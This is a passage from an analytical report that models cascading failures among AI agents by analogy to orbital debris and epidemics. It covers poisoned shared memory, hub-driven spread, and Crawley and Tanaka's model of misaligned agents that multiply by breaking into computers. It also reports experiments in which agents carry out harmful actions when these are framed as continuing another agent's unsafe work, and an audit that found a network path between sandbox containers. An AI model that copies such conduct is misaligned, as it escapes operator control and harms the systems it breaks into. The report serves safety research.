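| 26 January 2026 | – | 3.8 days |
| 20 March 2026 | – | 3.0 days |
| 4 May 2026 | – | 2.5 days |

On the revised calculation, the time fell by more than half in about ten months as operators launched more satellites. Comparing the first version's 2.8 days with the latest 2.5 would understate the change since June 2025, because the first figure predates the revision.

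The absolute values are less certain than the trend. The clock counts possible collisions, and assuming smaller sizes raises the June 2025 value from 5.5 to 23 days. The calculation also places objects at random within each altitude band, although simulations with the real orbits gave similar rates of close approaches, within a factor of two for most comparisons. Thiele and colleagues stress that a low value does not mean runaway growth has begun. The clock measures how soon a first collision might happen, while the runaway threshold depends on what happens to the fragments afterwards.

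Failures that affect every satellite at once are far more dangerous in the short term than the same number of scattered failures, but an average success rate for steering treats them the same. Suppose a software fault or solar storm stopped all manoeuvres for three days once a year. The success rate over the year would still be about 99%, and the formula would show only a modest loss. But at the clock's May 2026 value of 2.5 days, the chance of at least one possible collision during those three days is about 70%.

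In May 2024, a solar storm heated and expanded the upper atmosphere, and nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days to hold their positions. The unpredictable drag and the number of manoeuvres made collision risks very difficult to assess. Position errors in such conditions can reach several kilometres. A storm in 1859 was at least twice as intense as the one in 2024.

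### Do operators respond soon enough?

The runaway threshold assumes that operators keep replacing satellites however many they lose. Rao and Rondina (2022), in *The Economics of Orbit Use*, consider this unrealistic, because at some point operators would rather invest their money elsewhere. In their model, companies launch satellites until the expected profit from another one is zero. This happens when

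annual chance of losing a satellite = annual profit ÷ launch cost − interest rate,

where profit excludes the cost of building and launching the satellite, which counts as part of the launch cost. For example, if a satellite earns 15% of its cost each year and the interest rate is 5%, companies keep launching until each satellite has a 10% chance of destruction per year. Above that level of risk, launches stop. This response can prevent runaway growth that a model with constant replacement would predict.

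But companies respond only to the risk to their own satellites and ignore the risk that each launch adds for everyone else. Launching less also doesn't remove debris that is already in orbit. Rao and Rondina prove that from almost any starting point, satellites or debris will overshoot their stable level. If debris is by then dense enough to multiply through collisions among its own pieces, it will keep growing even if launches stop.

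They simulated the band between 600 and 650 kilometres from 2020 onwards and found that it would pass this point of no return between 2040 and 2184. The earliest dates require profits per satellite to grow by more than 8% a year. The timing also depends heavily on how many fragments a collision between two pieces of debris creates. With more than 450 fragments per collision, the band had already passed the point by 2023, while with fewer than about 120 it would not do so until after the year 3000. This wide range makes the dates unreliable as forecasts, but the overshoot does not depend on these figures.

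Charging operators for the risk they impose on others would make them respond earlier. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) describe orbit as a tragedy of the commons and argue for fees on its use. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) proposes tying such a fee to the hazard each object is likely to add. In one of Rao and Rondina's examples, a single planner who accounted for all these costs would keep about half as many satellites as competing companies and allow about 80% less debris. Even that planner might accept eventual runaway debris growth if the early profits were large enough.

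The signal that triggers a response also matters. Gopalan and Honnappa show that limiting launches by the number of working satellites backfires, because the limit allows more launches as debris destroys satellites. Limiting them by the number of fragments can remove the high-debris state at launch rates where both states were possible. However, fragments are a late signal, because when launches rise gradually past the tipping point, debris stays low for a while before it jumps. Meanwhile, operators keep adding satellites to an orbit that looks healthy. To avoid a growing delay, the limit has to tighten as soon as fragments begin to accumulate.

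Cutting launches may also have little effect in a small region. *Narrow-Shell Stochasticity in Source-Sink Models of the Low Earth Orbit Environment* (2026) takes a target level of debris from a model that leaves out chance, and compares it with simulations that include chance. In a shell of 3.2 million cubic kilometres, reducing launches to about two thirds of the baseline brought debris down to the target. In a shell a tenth of that size, fewer launches reduced debris somewhat, but no cut reached the target.

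## What would count as collisions, fragments and drag among AI agents?

The table proposes counterparts of the orbital model's intact objects, collisions, fragments and drag for four kinds of cascade among AI agents.

| Cascade | Population at risk | Harmful encounter | New hazards | How they disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions passed from agent to agent | Agents that read the same messages or files | An agent reads an instruction and follows it | Copies in the agent's own messages and files | Operators delete them, or agents stop reading them |
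| Errors copied into shared records | Agents that rely on the records | An agent uses a false entry in its work | New entries that repeat the error, and logs of the faulty work | Someone corrects or deletes them, or true entries dilute them |
| Extra work and retries | A service with limited capacity and the agents that need it | A request reaches a full service and fails | Repeated requests, and new demand on other services | The service catches up, or the agents give up |
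| Agents that start further agents | Computing power and accounts that agents can use | An agent with a flawed task starts others to work on it | More agents with the same flaw | They finish, use up their budget, or operators stop them |

The first two cascades fit the orbital model best, because a single text can cause a failure on its own, as a single fragment can. Overload fits less well, because one extra request to a service usually harms nobody, and failures begin only when total requests exceed what the service can handle. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes an overload of this kind, in which agents respond to an outage by renting servers elsewhere. The nearest orbital counterpart is the limited capacity for avoidance manoeuvres, which can trap an orbit in a state with a lot of debris.

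When agents start further agents, the new hazards are themselves agents. Their number can grow without any encounters between them, so this kind of growth has no critical density. A single flawed agent can be enough to set it off if each flawed agent starts, on average, more than one other before it stops. The ecological model of misaligned agents has a critical population size only because its agents benefit from cooperating.

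### Encounters that depend on the reader

A debris fragment strikes anything in its path, but a harmful text has no effect until an agent reads it, and the agent may then ignore it. The counterpart of the orbital collision rate is therefore the number of agents that read the text multiplied by the share of them that pass the harm on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* divides the process further into a first deviation, a path to other agents, exposure, adoption and recovery.

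The share of readers who adopt a text also depends on what else they read. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent answered questions using only a memory that six other agents had filled. It repeated a false entry almost every time, unless the memory also contained a true entry on the same point.

Copies of an error can reinforce one another, too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that answered the same question 150 times, each time reading eight of its stored records and adding its answer to the store. The more of those eight records were false, the more likely its new answer was to be false. In 220 runs that began with nine false records out of ten and had no attacker adding more, 173 ended with mostly false stores, 39 with mostly true ones, and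 only 8 in between.

In Kessler and Anz-Meador's formula, each fragment has the same chance of hitting a satellite however many other fragments there are. But among agents, R may rise as copies of a false entry accumulate, so a chain that would die out if it started from one copy could grow if it started from ten.

Agents also differ from satellites in that they can affect each other only through a channel, which someone usually created on purpose, whereas two satellites can collide if their orbits cross. Changing a permission can separate two agents, but nobody can put a wall between crossing orbits. Satellite operators do have some control, as Lewis points out, because they can pick orbits and designs that keep a constellation below its threshold.

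But designers do not always know which channels exist. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* reports an audit of 14 publicly documented setups for running or testing agents. In one, mini-SWE-agent, two runs could exchange data over a default network even though they were in separate containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. Another, Harbor, gave each run its own network and blocked the exchange. The researchers supplied the network address, so the test showed that a path existed, not that agents would find it. A diagram of which agents are supposed to communicate may therefore leave out some of the links that determine R.

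### Failed agents keep working

A catastrophic collision destroys a satellite and releases its fragments once. A misled agent usually keeps running, and may be hard to notice if it does its other tasks correctly. It can produce harmful messages for as long as it runs, so the number of new hazards per failure depends on how quickly someone stops it. An agent that sends two harmful messages an hour will have sent 48 if nobody stops it for a day.

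A restarted agent can fail again, so a cascade need not run out of targets even if no new agents are added. In this respect, a self-sustaining cascade is easier to imagine among agents than among satellites.

### Copies without mass

Mass limits how far debris can multiply. *Ground to Dust* (2025) considers megaswarms, hypothetical swarms made up of huge numbers of structures around a star. If their builders abandoned them, collisions would break the structures into smaller and smaller pieces until only dust remained. Copying a text, by contrast, doesn't use up the original, and the copy can be just as harmful and takes almost no resources to make.

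The amount of text agents read limits the harm that copies of a false record can do. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the store grew from 10 records to 160, but the agent still read only eight at a time. If eight copies of a false record had filled everything it read, a thousand copies would have been no worse.

Copies of agents are more like physical objects, because each needs computing power that someone must pay for. A similar limit applies when agents hand work to existing agents. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. A few chains of delegated work became very large, but the largest were rarer than the overall pattern would predict. They link this cut-off to limits on how much text an agent can take in and produce. Each group had a fixed number of agents, so the experiment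 could not measure how fast agents would multiply if they could start new ones.

### Residue as the counterpart of debris

Even a misbehaving agent is more like a satellite than a fragment, because operators deploy it to do useful work and can retire it. The closer counterpart of debris is residue, meaning whatever an agent leaves behind that can affect others after it stops. This can include messages, memory files, credentials and queued tasks.

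*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It also lists permissions, unfinished commitments and triggers (conditions that make an agent act) among the things that persist. A stored credential can still grant access long after its owner meant it to lapse. A summary from months ago can override newer evidence if the agent retrieves it more readily. In an example from *MemSecBench* (2026), an agent stores a temporary instruction without its time limit, so the instruction becomes a permanent rule and later causes an error.

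Such errors affect later work even when nobody planted them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a driving agent that reused its own imperfect past plans with a version that retrieved only correct ones. The agent that reused its own plans performed worse from the start.

Residue can also create more residue. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent might store a faulty rule, follow it in a task and save a record of what it did. The agent could later derive a new rule with the same fault from that record. Deleting the first rule would leave the record and the new rule in place.

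Wang and colleagues also compared agents that stored such rules with agents that discarded them after each task. On simulated household tasks, discarding the rules raised the success rate of Llama-4-Scout from 27% to 55%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next from 93% to 96%. Stored rules therefore did harm, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from faulty rules producing more faulty rules. They also define a "reproduction coefficient", the chance that a new rule is faulty if it comes from a task done using a faulty rule. They warn that this coefficient can't be used as R because it doesn't count how many new faulty rules each faulty rule produces.

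Residue has no automatic equivalent of drag. A fragment at 500 kilometres will eventually fall on its own, but a file stays until a person or a scheduled program deletes it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that a memory that only adds entries fills up with stale and contradictory advice, and recommends deciding whether to add, merge, replace, quarantine or reject each entry. Even deletion may be incomplete, because a deleted record can survive in summaries made from it, as Ding and colleagues note.

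True records can dilute false ones, but each has less effect as the store grows. Adding one true record reduces the false share by about 9% of its value in a store of ten records, but by only 0.6% in a store of 160. While false records are still rare, an agent that reads *k* records before writing a new one will rarely read more than one false record at a time. According to Chen and colleagues' model, the false share grows if the agent copies a false record it has read more than one time in *k*, or 12.5% of the time when it reads eight.

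This is the condition that R exceeds one, with dilution in place of drag. A copying threshold of 1/*k* correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs that used real facts. But the threshold assumes that the agent picks records at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity to the question instead, the share of runs in which false records took over changed by up to 50 percentage points.

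Unlike a fragment in orbit, which carries its own destructive energy, residue does nothing by itself. A false entry harms nobody if no agent opens the file, and if an operator stops every agent, the failures stop at once. One could therefore argue that the agents are the real hazard, because they do everything that causes harm.

This objection is correct that R depends on the readers as well as on the residue. But operators keep memory files so that agents will read them. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), which proposes a check on new memories, points out that a false entry can be as relevant, new and recent as the true one. A retrieval system that works well will therefore keep finding it. Some residue, such as a queued task or a trigger, can also start an agent that then reads the rest. If the same files are still there when agents restart, stopping every agent only pauses the cascade. Residue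 is like debris in how it persists and spreads harm, but it does harm only when agents act on it.

### A false entry in a shared file

Suppose 100 agents process a company's invoices and share a memory file. One of them misreads an email and writes in the file that invoices from a certain supplier need no second approval. On average, four agents a day handle an invoice from this supplier and read the entry. One in ten of these readers skips the second approval, which counts as a failure. In half of these failures, the agent also repeats the error in a new note in the file. Each false entry stays for ten days on average before someone deletes it.

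During those ten days, agents read the entry 40 times. This causes four failures, which add two new false entries. Since each failure leaves half an entry on average,

R = 0.5 entries × 4 readers a day × 10 days × 0.1 = 2.

| Change to the example | R |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The operator shuts down the agent that wrote the first entry | about 2 |
| False entries last four days instead of ten | 0.8 |
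| 4% of readers skip the approval instead of 10% | 0.8 |
| One failure in five leaves a new entry, instead of one in two | 0.8 |
| Agents can read the file but not write to it | 0 |

Shutting down the first agent barely helps, because 99 others still read the file. Deleting only the first entry after ten days would leave two other entries on average. If agents can't write to the file, R is zero, but the first entry still causes four failures before someone deletes it.

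With an R of 2, the errors multiply at first but cannot grow without limit, because only four of these invoices arrive each day. If agents read every copy and each copy has a separate one-in-ten chance of misleading them, the file settles at about 16 false entries, and about 3.3 of the four daily invoices go through without a second approval. This cascade is self-sustaining, but it is more like debris settling at a higher equilibrium than like runaway growth.

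How often a failure leaves a new false entry is the least certain of these figures. Li and colleagues ran their six agents with and without access to each other's stored entries, and let them add anything they liked. With access, agents based on Claude Opus 5 proposed almost four times as many entries, but 28 false entries were stored, compared with 27 without access. The agents mostly agreed with errors that had come from outside, so R was probably close to zero.

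Those runs lasted only six rounds, and the agents chose what to write. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where false records often took over, the agent ran for 150 steps and had to store every answer. So a shared file is probably much closer to the threshold if agents automatically save their conclusions in it than if they mainly read it.

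## Does a larger population of agents make each failure spread further?

In the invoice example, four agents a day read each false entry because the supplier sent four invoices a day. If the company doubled its agents from 100 to 200 without receiving more invoices, R would still be 2, since each agent would handle half as many. If the supplier sent twice as many invoices, R would rise to 4 with the original 100 agents. A critical density of agents can exist only where adding agents means that more of them read each hazard.

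### Density-dependent and frequency-dependent contact

Epidemiologists face the same problem with animals. *How should pathogen transmission be modelled?* (McCallum, Barlow and Hone, 2001) compares two formulas for the number of new infections in a given time. The formulas use *S* for the density of healthy animals, *I* for the density of infected ones, *N* for the total, and β for a coefficient of how readily the infection passes on.

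- Density-dependent contact: β*SI*
- Frequency-dependent contact: β*SI*/*N*

In the first formula, each animal meets more others as the population gets denser. In the second, each animal meets the same number of others at any density, and *I*/*N* is the infected share of those it meets. Modellers often use the second formula for sexually transmitted diseases, because an animal's number of partners depends little on density.

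Suppose infected animals die or recover at a rate *d*, so that each stays infectious for 1/*d* on average. Early in an outbreak nearly every animal is healthy, so *S* is about equal to *N*. With density-dependent contact, *R* is then β*N*/*d*, which exceeds one when *N* is above the critical density *d*/β. With frequency-dependent contact, *R* is β/*d*, which does not depend on *N*, so there is no critical density.

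Suppose each failed agent writes to five fixed partners, and 16% of them pass the harm on. Each failure then causes 0.8 more on average (R = 0.8), whether a company has 1,000 agents or 1,000,000. If all the agents instead read one message board, and each reader has a 0.08% chance of passing a harmful post on, R grows with the number of agents. It is 0.8 with 1,000 agents, exceeds one above 1,250, and reaches 800 with 1,000,000.

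The kind of contact also determines which remedies work. Farmers and wildlife managers often cull animals to bring a population below its threshold, but McCallum and colleagues point out that this fails if contact is frequency-dependent. In that case, the share of animals that can catch the disease has to fall below 1/R. With an R of 1.2, making 17% of agents resistant would stop chains from growing, whether there are 1,000 agents or 1,000,000. Halving the number of agents would not help if each remaining agent still had as many partners.

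A population can grow without becoming denser. In one experiment that McCallum and colleagues describe, researchers exposed pigs to a virus in groups of ten and in a group of forty, which had a pen four times as large. The virus spread at about the same rate in both, but because the density was also the same, the experiment could not show whether crowding matters. Agents do not occupy space, so the closest thing to density is the number of agents that can read the same text. A company that grows from 1,000 agents to 1,000,000 by adding 999 separate workspaces of 1,000 agents each has not raised its density in this sense.

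### How many agents read the same text?

A message board produces density-dependent contact only if every agent reads every post. Suppose each agent writes one post a day and can read 20. Each post gets 20 readers on average, however many agents use the board, because newcomers write as well as read. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *MoltGraph* (2026) counted 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments in 30 days, or fewer than two comments per post, although many agents probably read posts without commenting.

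In a small group, each agent can still read everything. Contact is therefore density-dependent at first and levels off as the group grows. McCallum and colleagues list a formula for this, in which the number of contacts is

*N*/(1 − ε + ε*N*).

Contacts are proportional to *N* when ε is 0 and do not depend on *N* when ε is 1. When ε is 0.05, they level off at 20 as *N* grows. The table applies these three kinds of contact to agents, using invented probabilities that a reader passes the harm on.

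| Agents | R, five partners each (16% pass it on) | R, all read everything (0.08%) | R, readers level off at 20 (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 1.20 |

In the last column, the threshold is about 95 agents, but increasing the population from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises R by only 2%. If 4% of readers pass the harm on instead of 6%, R never exceeds 0.8, so there is no threshold. So where attention is limited, a critical density is most likely to appear in small groups, and further growth adds little risk per failure in a fleet that is already large.

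*Host-pathogen time series data in wildlife support a transmission function* reports that animal data also favour something between the two pure forms, though it notes that the formulas have rarely been tested. Simple density-dependent contact did not adequately describe transmission in the small-scale experiments that McCallum and colleagues reviewed. In one experiment, the density of army-worm larvae on each plant made no difference, but growing up in a crowd changed how easily the larvae caught a virus. Crowding might affect agents similarly, since Chen and colleagues' agent was more likely to repeat an error after reading more copies of it.

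Some texts do reach every agent, such as a file of standing instructions that each loads at startup. If the agents can also write to that file, contact is density-dependent even if they read little else. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* makes the related point that a shared resource can expose agents that are otherwise independent. A critical density is therefore more plausible for a file like this than for a fleet as a whole.

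### A few agents with very many links

How agents are linked can affect how far a failure spreads, even when the number of agents stays the same. *Contagion Networks* (2026) studied how preferences spread among three agents. The drift in preferences faded when the agents were linked in a chain, but the measured influences implied that it would grow by a factor of 1.39 per round if every agent could affect every other. The evidence is weak because the study had only three agents and a handful of repeats, and the shifts in behaviour were tiny.

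In *Critical Mass*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Jenkins (2026) derives thresholds in population size, network density and communication bandwidth above which malicious coordination among agents sustains itself, and reports simulations that agree with them. The transition resembles percolation, in which a connected cluster spanning much of a network suddenly appears.

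In a random network of *N* members where each pair has a link with probability *P*, the average member has *P*(*N* − 1) links. The large cluster appears once this average exceeds one, which takes about 1,000 members if *P* is 0.1%. Population size matters here because *P* is fixed, so the average member gains links as the network grows. If new agents join without raising the average number of links, *P* falls as *N* rises and the network gets no closer to the threshold.

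That reasoning can fail when a few members have far more links than the rest. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied infections that members can catch again after recovering, as a restarted agent can fail again. They define a spreading rate λ, the rate at which an infection crosses a link divided by the rate at which members recover. If everyone has *k* links, the infection persists when λ exceeds 1/*k*. If the numbers of links differ, the threshold is

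λ = (average of *k*)/(average of *k*²).

Squaring gives great weight to hubs, the members with the most links. A hub is more likely to catch an infection and can then pass it to more members. Suppose 9,900 agents have 5 links each and 100 agents have 200. The average number of links is 6.95 and the average square is about 425, so the threshold is 0.016. If all 10,000 agents had about seven links, the threshold would be 0.14, nearly nine times as high.

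In a scale-free network, the number of members with *k* links falls only as a power of *k*, such as *k*⁻³. As the network grows, the average of *k*² grows without limit and the threshold approaches zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks of up to 8.5 million members and found no threshold.

But an infection that persists may still be extremely rare. In their model with an average of six links per node, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), which is 0.25% at λ = 0.05 and about one in nine million at λ = 0.02. They thought this explained why computer viruses in the late 1990s persisted for months, even though anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks, but infected only a tiny fraction of computers.

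Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, later calculated how the threshold falls with size. If the share of members with *k* links falls off as *k*^(−2.5), the threshold is proportional to *N*^(−1/3), where *N* is the number of members. With an average of about six links, the threshold is 0.05 for 1,000 members and 0.005 for 1,000,000. If every member has six links, it is about 0.17 at any size. So a larger population can make failures spread further even if the average agent has no more partners, because the largest hub grows, from about 200 links to 20,000 in this example.

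Whether the largest hub keeps growing matters more than the shape of the network. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) shows that for infections that can recur, the threshold falls to zero if the largest hub's number of links rises without limit as the network grows. If each member can catch the infection only once, there can still be a threshold in networks whose links are more evenly spread. Real networks always have some limit on links and so some threshold, but according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), assuming that every member has the same number of links can make the calculated threshold ten or more times too high.

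Moltbook has such hubs. MoltGraph found that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of all engagement, and *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found an account with 1,031 incoming links. Neither found that the links strictly follow a power law, but the hubs are large enough that the average number of links is misleading.

An agent has to both read and write to relay harm. Thousands of agents may read a page of announcements that only people can edit, but the page cannot pass on an agent's error. A coordinating agent that collects reports from 1,000 others and sends instructions back can pick up an error from one of them and pass it to the rest. The formula above assumes two-way links, so it overestimates the danger from accounts that many agents read but that read little themselves.

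### Can more links stop a cascade?

So far, we have assumed that each contact has its own chance of passing the failure on. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied members that switch only when a certain fraction of their neighbours have switched. If that fraction is 18%, an agent with five neighbours fails when one of them does (20%), but an agent with six needs two failed neighbours, because one is only 17%. An extra link therefore gives failures another path but also makes the agent at each end harder to tip.

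Watts's condition for large cascades is that R exceeds one, where R is the average number of further agents that a newly tipped agent tips while nearly everyone else is sound. For links placed at random and a fraction of 18%, his formula gives the following values.

| Average number of links | R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

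Large cascades are possible only when members average between about one link and a calculated upper limit of just under six. Near the lower limit, cascades of all sizes occur. Near the upper limit, almost every failure dies out at once, but the rare exception spreads through nearly the whole network. In a simulation with 1,000 members and an average of 6.14 links, slightly above the calculated limit, only one of 1,000 random shocks spread that far. A long record of small, contained failures is therefore poor evidence that a densely connected system is safe.

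In this model, hubs also make a very uneven network less vulnerable to random shocks than an even one, because a hub with 200 neighbours fails only after 36 of them have failed. But a large cascade is more likely when the first failure happens at a hub than when it happens elsewhere.

Which model fits depends on how agents respond to what they read. An agent that follows a planted instruction after reading it once fits the epidemic models. An agent that compares several records is more like a member of Watts's network, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, one true entry in memory could offset a false one. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) found that alarm in a simulated evacuation spread as in a simple epidemic model, and that adding a critical mass to the model did not improve the fit.

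If agents follow the majority of what they read, a larger population can make a single failure less dangerous. One false post is 10% of a board with ten posts but 0.1% of a board with 1,000. A threshold then applies to the share of agents that fail, not their number. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) found such thresholds in simulations of cooperation, at about 10% when agents followed the majority in groups of three and 15% in groups of five. It predicts that Moltbook would need more than 30% and compares this with the platform's 6.5% reply rate, which is only a loose measure of how many agents take part.

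### Agents that cooperate to add more agents

When agents cooperate, population size can matter even if contact between them doesn't increase. The most complete model of this is in *Ecology of AI Agents*, by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka (October 2026). In the model, misaligned agents multiply by obtaining computing power, for example by breaking into computers.

They begin with *N* agents that work independently. In each round, every agent makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability *q* and adds κ new agents on average. Meanwhile, a share μ of the agents disappears, for example because an operator shuts them down or their budget runs out. The population changes by

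*N*(κ*q* − μ)

per round. It grows if *q* exceeds μ/κ and shrinks if *q* is lower, whatever the value of *N*. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the break-even probability is 20%. With a success rate of 10%, a population of 100 gains 5 agents and loses 10, and a population of 10,000 gains 500 and loses 1,000. Both shrink by 5%, so independent agents have no critical population size.

Cooperating agents make one joint attempt per round, and every member adds κ agents if it succeeds. The equation stays the same except that the probability of success, *p*, now rises with *N*. Crawley and Tanaka derive this rise by treating an attempt as a search through a tree of possible steps. Each further level of the tree multiplies the number of paths, so the work needed grows exponentially with depth. They assume that total work is proportional to *N*, and that each small increase in depth eliminates the same fraction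 of the remaining failures. If *N*₀ agents succeed with probability *p*₀, then *N* agents succeed with probability

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*g*).

Here *g* is the collaboration gain, which measures how much additional agents help. The critical population size is the value of *N* at which *p* equals μ/κ. Setting them equal gives

(1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*g*) = 1 − μ/κ,

and solving for *N* gives

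*N*crit = *N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/*g*).

In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even probability is 20%, and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The critical population size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. A laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would see the population shrink and might conclude that the agents were safe, although 500 of them would multiply.

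In this model, R is the average number of agents that one member adds before it disappears, which equals *p* divided by the break-even probability. In the illustration, R is 0.5 for 16 agents, 1 for 463 and only 1.4 for 10,000. In the simple density-dependent model, R is proportional to *N*, so it would rise more than twentyfold between 463 agents and 10,000.

### How reliable is a threshold of 463?

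R rises so slowly with *N* that small changes to the assumptions change the threshold a lot. The formula raises the ratio 0.9/0.8 to the power 1/0.035, or about 29. Crawley and Tanaka report the value 463, and the other values in the table come from applying their formula to different inputs.

| Change to the illustration | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubles to 0.07 | about 86 |
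| Collaboration gain halves to 0.0175 | about 13,400 |
| 16 agents succeed 12% of the time instead of 10% | about 244 |
| Losses rise by a quarter (break-even 25%) | about 2,900 |
| Losses double (break-even 40%) | about 1.7 million |

The collaboration gain is also hard to measure. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of exploiting known software flaws. The fitted gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the agents used. With these gains and the illustration's other values, the threshold would be between about 88 and 1,780 agents. Each fit relies on three data points, and the test did not involve agents adding members to a group, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that their model is not inconsistent with the data.

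Large groups may also waste effort by duplicating one another's searches. If useful work grows as *N*^0.72 instead of *N*, the threshold rises from 463 to 1,714. If a shared channel makes work level off, the threshold is about 550 in one example and disappears if the collaboration gain is below 0.026. In another example, coordination eventually takes more effort than the extra agents add, and only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow. A group above that range would shrink, so it would be no more dangerous than a small one unless it could split up.

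The model also assumes that each agent's risk of being lost does not depend on population size. If larger groups are easier to detect, this assumption overstates the danger. Doubling the population from 463 agents to 926 raises the chance of success from 20% to about 22%, so if the share of agents lost also rose by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, the larger group would not grow either.

A population of agents can have a critical size even if the agents work independently, so a critical size doesn't show that they cooperate. Suppose the agents add 5% to their number each day, and operators can find and shut down at most 50 a day, however many there are. A population of 900 gains 45 a day and loses 50, so it shrinks, while one of 1,100 gains 55 and loses 50, so it grows. The threshold of 1,000 comes entirely from the limit on shutdowns.

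The model also assumes that each member can add κ agents whenever a joint attempt succeeds. That might be true of a flaw that lets every agent break into a different computer, but a stolen password to one machine makes room for the same number of agents however large the group is. With a loss rate of 10%, a group of 463 needs about 46 new members per round to maintain its size. If a success makes room for 50 agents and happens one time in five, the group gains only ten per round on average and shrinks. A larger group would need even more new members. Because the model leaves out scarcity, growth above the threshold has no limit, but in reality computing power or vulnerable machines would eventually run out.

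Chance matters more than the equation for averages suggests, because all the agents succeed or fail together. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, a group at the threshold grows by 40% in one round out of five and shrinks by 10% in the other four. The average change is zero, but a typical group shrinks by about 1.7% per round, since a few lucky groups account for most of the growth. A group would typically grow only above about 1,900 members. In orbit, chance matters less when there are many fragments, but adding agents doesn't have the same effect because they all share a single attempt.

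### How does this threshold differ from the orbital one?

The orbital thresholds are numbers of targets, and the initial number of fragments does not affect whether R exceeds one. Crawley and Tanaka's model counts the agents, which are the hazards, and assumes an unlimited supply of computers to break into. The starting number of agents therefore determines whether the group tends to grow or shrink. A group of 400 would shrink on average, but if 100 more agents joined even once, the group of 500 would then grow on its own.

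A single event can therefore start the growth. An explosion cannot do this in the simple orbital model, but it can push an orbit into a lasting high-debris state in Gopalan and Honnappa's model, where the capacity to avoid collisions is limited.

The population in question is also much smaller than the number of agents in use. It includes only agents that can jointly obtain resources and add members, so the millions of agents in a company register would not automatically count. Crawley and Tanaka also count a controller and its subagents as one member if they act as a single system, so a task force of 10,000 agents under one controller could be a population of one.

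Crawley and Tanaka say their model does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold. The largest group of agents they found in public results on cybersecurity tasks had 16 members, while OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem. They propose that laboratories gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how the success rate changes, and repeat this for each new generation of models.

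Such tests would need many attempts. In the illustration, 64 agents would succeed 14.3% of the time, or 12.2% if the collaboration gain is half as large. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,000 attempts by the whole group, even if the success rate of 16 agents were known exactly. That small difference separates a threshold of 463 agents from one of about 13,400.

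## What have experiments and incidents shown about spread between AI agents?

R depends on how many agents read a harmful text and on the share of them that pass the harm on. Researchers can measure that share by giving the text to agents one at a time. The number of readers is harder to reproduce in a lab, because it depends on how a real deployment connects its agents and how soon someone removes the text. Most experiments are therefore better evidence of how easily agents mislead one another than of whether a cascade would last.

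Harmful content has passed between agents in simulations since at least 2024. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment from that year, Agent Smith, in which one altered image in a single agent's memory spread through a population as agents interacted in pairs. The 2026 experiments use newer models, many with their own tools and files.

### Do agents continue another agent's unsafe work?

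Zhuque Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested this in 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software. Each scenario offered the agent one harmful action and one safe way to finish. The researchers gave the agent an ordinary task, asked it directly to take the harmful action, or told it to continue from a record of another agent's work that stopped just before the harmful action. A model with weakened safeguards had produced these records. The researchers counted harm only if the tested agent carried out the action. They ran each scenario once per model and condition.

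| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Three of the four models were much more likely to carry out a harmful task when it looked like work in progress than when someone asked for it directly. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests can therefore overestimate how well the model resists other agents. The fourth model, Qwen, mostly obeyed even the direct request.

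When the researchers cut some records short, DeepSeek did no harm, but this is poor evidence of resistance because it always ran out of time or left the task unresolved. The smaller GLM model did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened record still contained a complete action, and in none of the 38 where the record broke off in the middle of text or reasoning.

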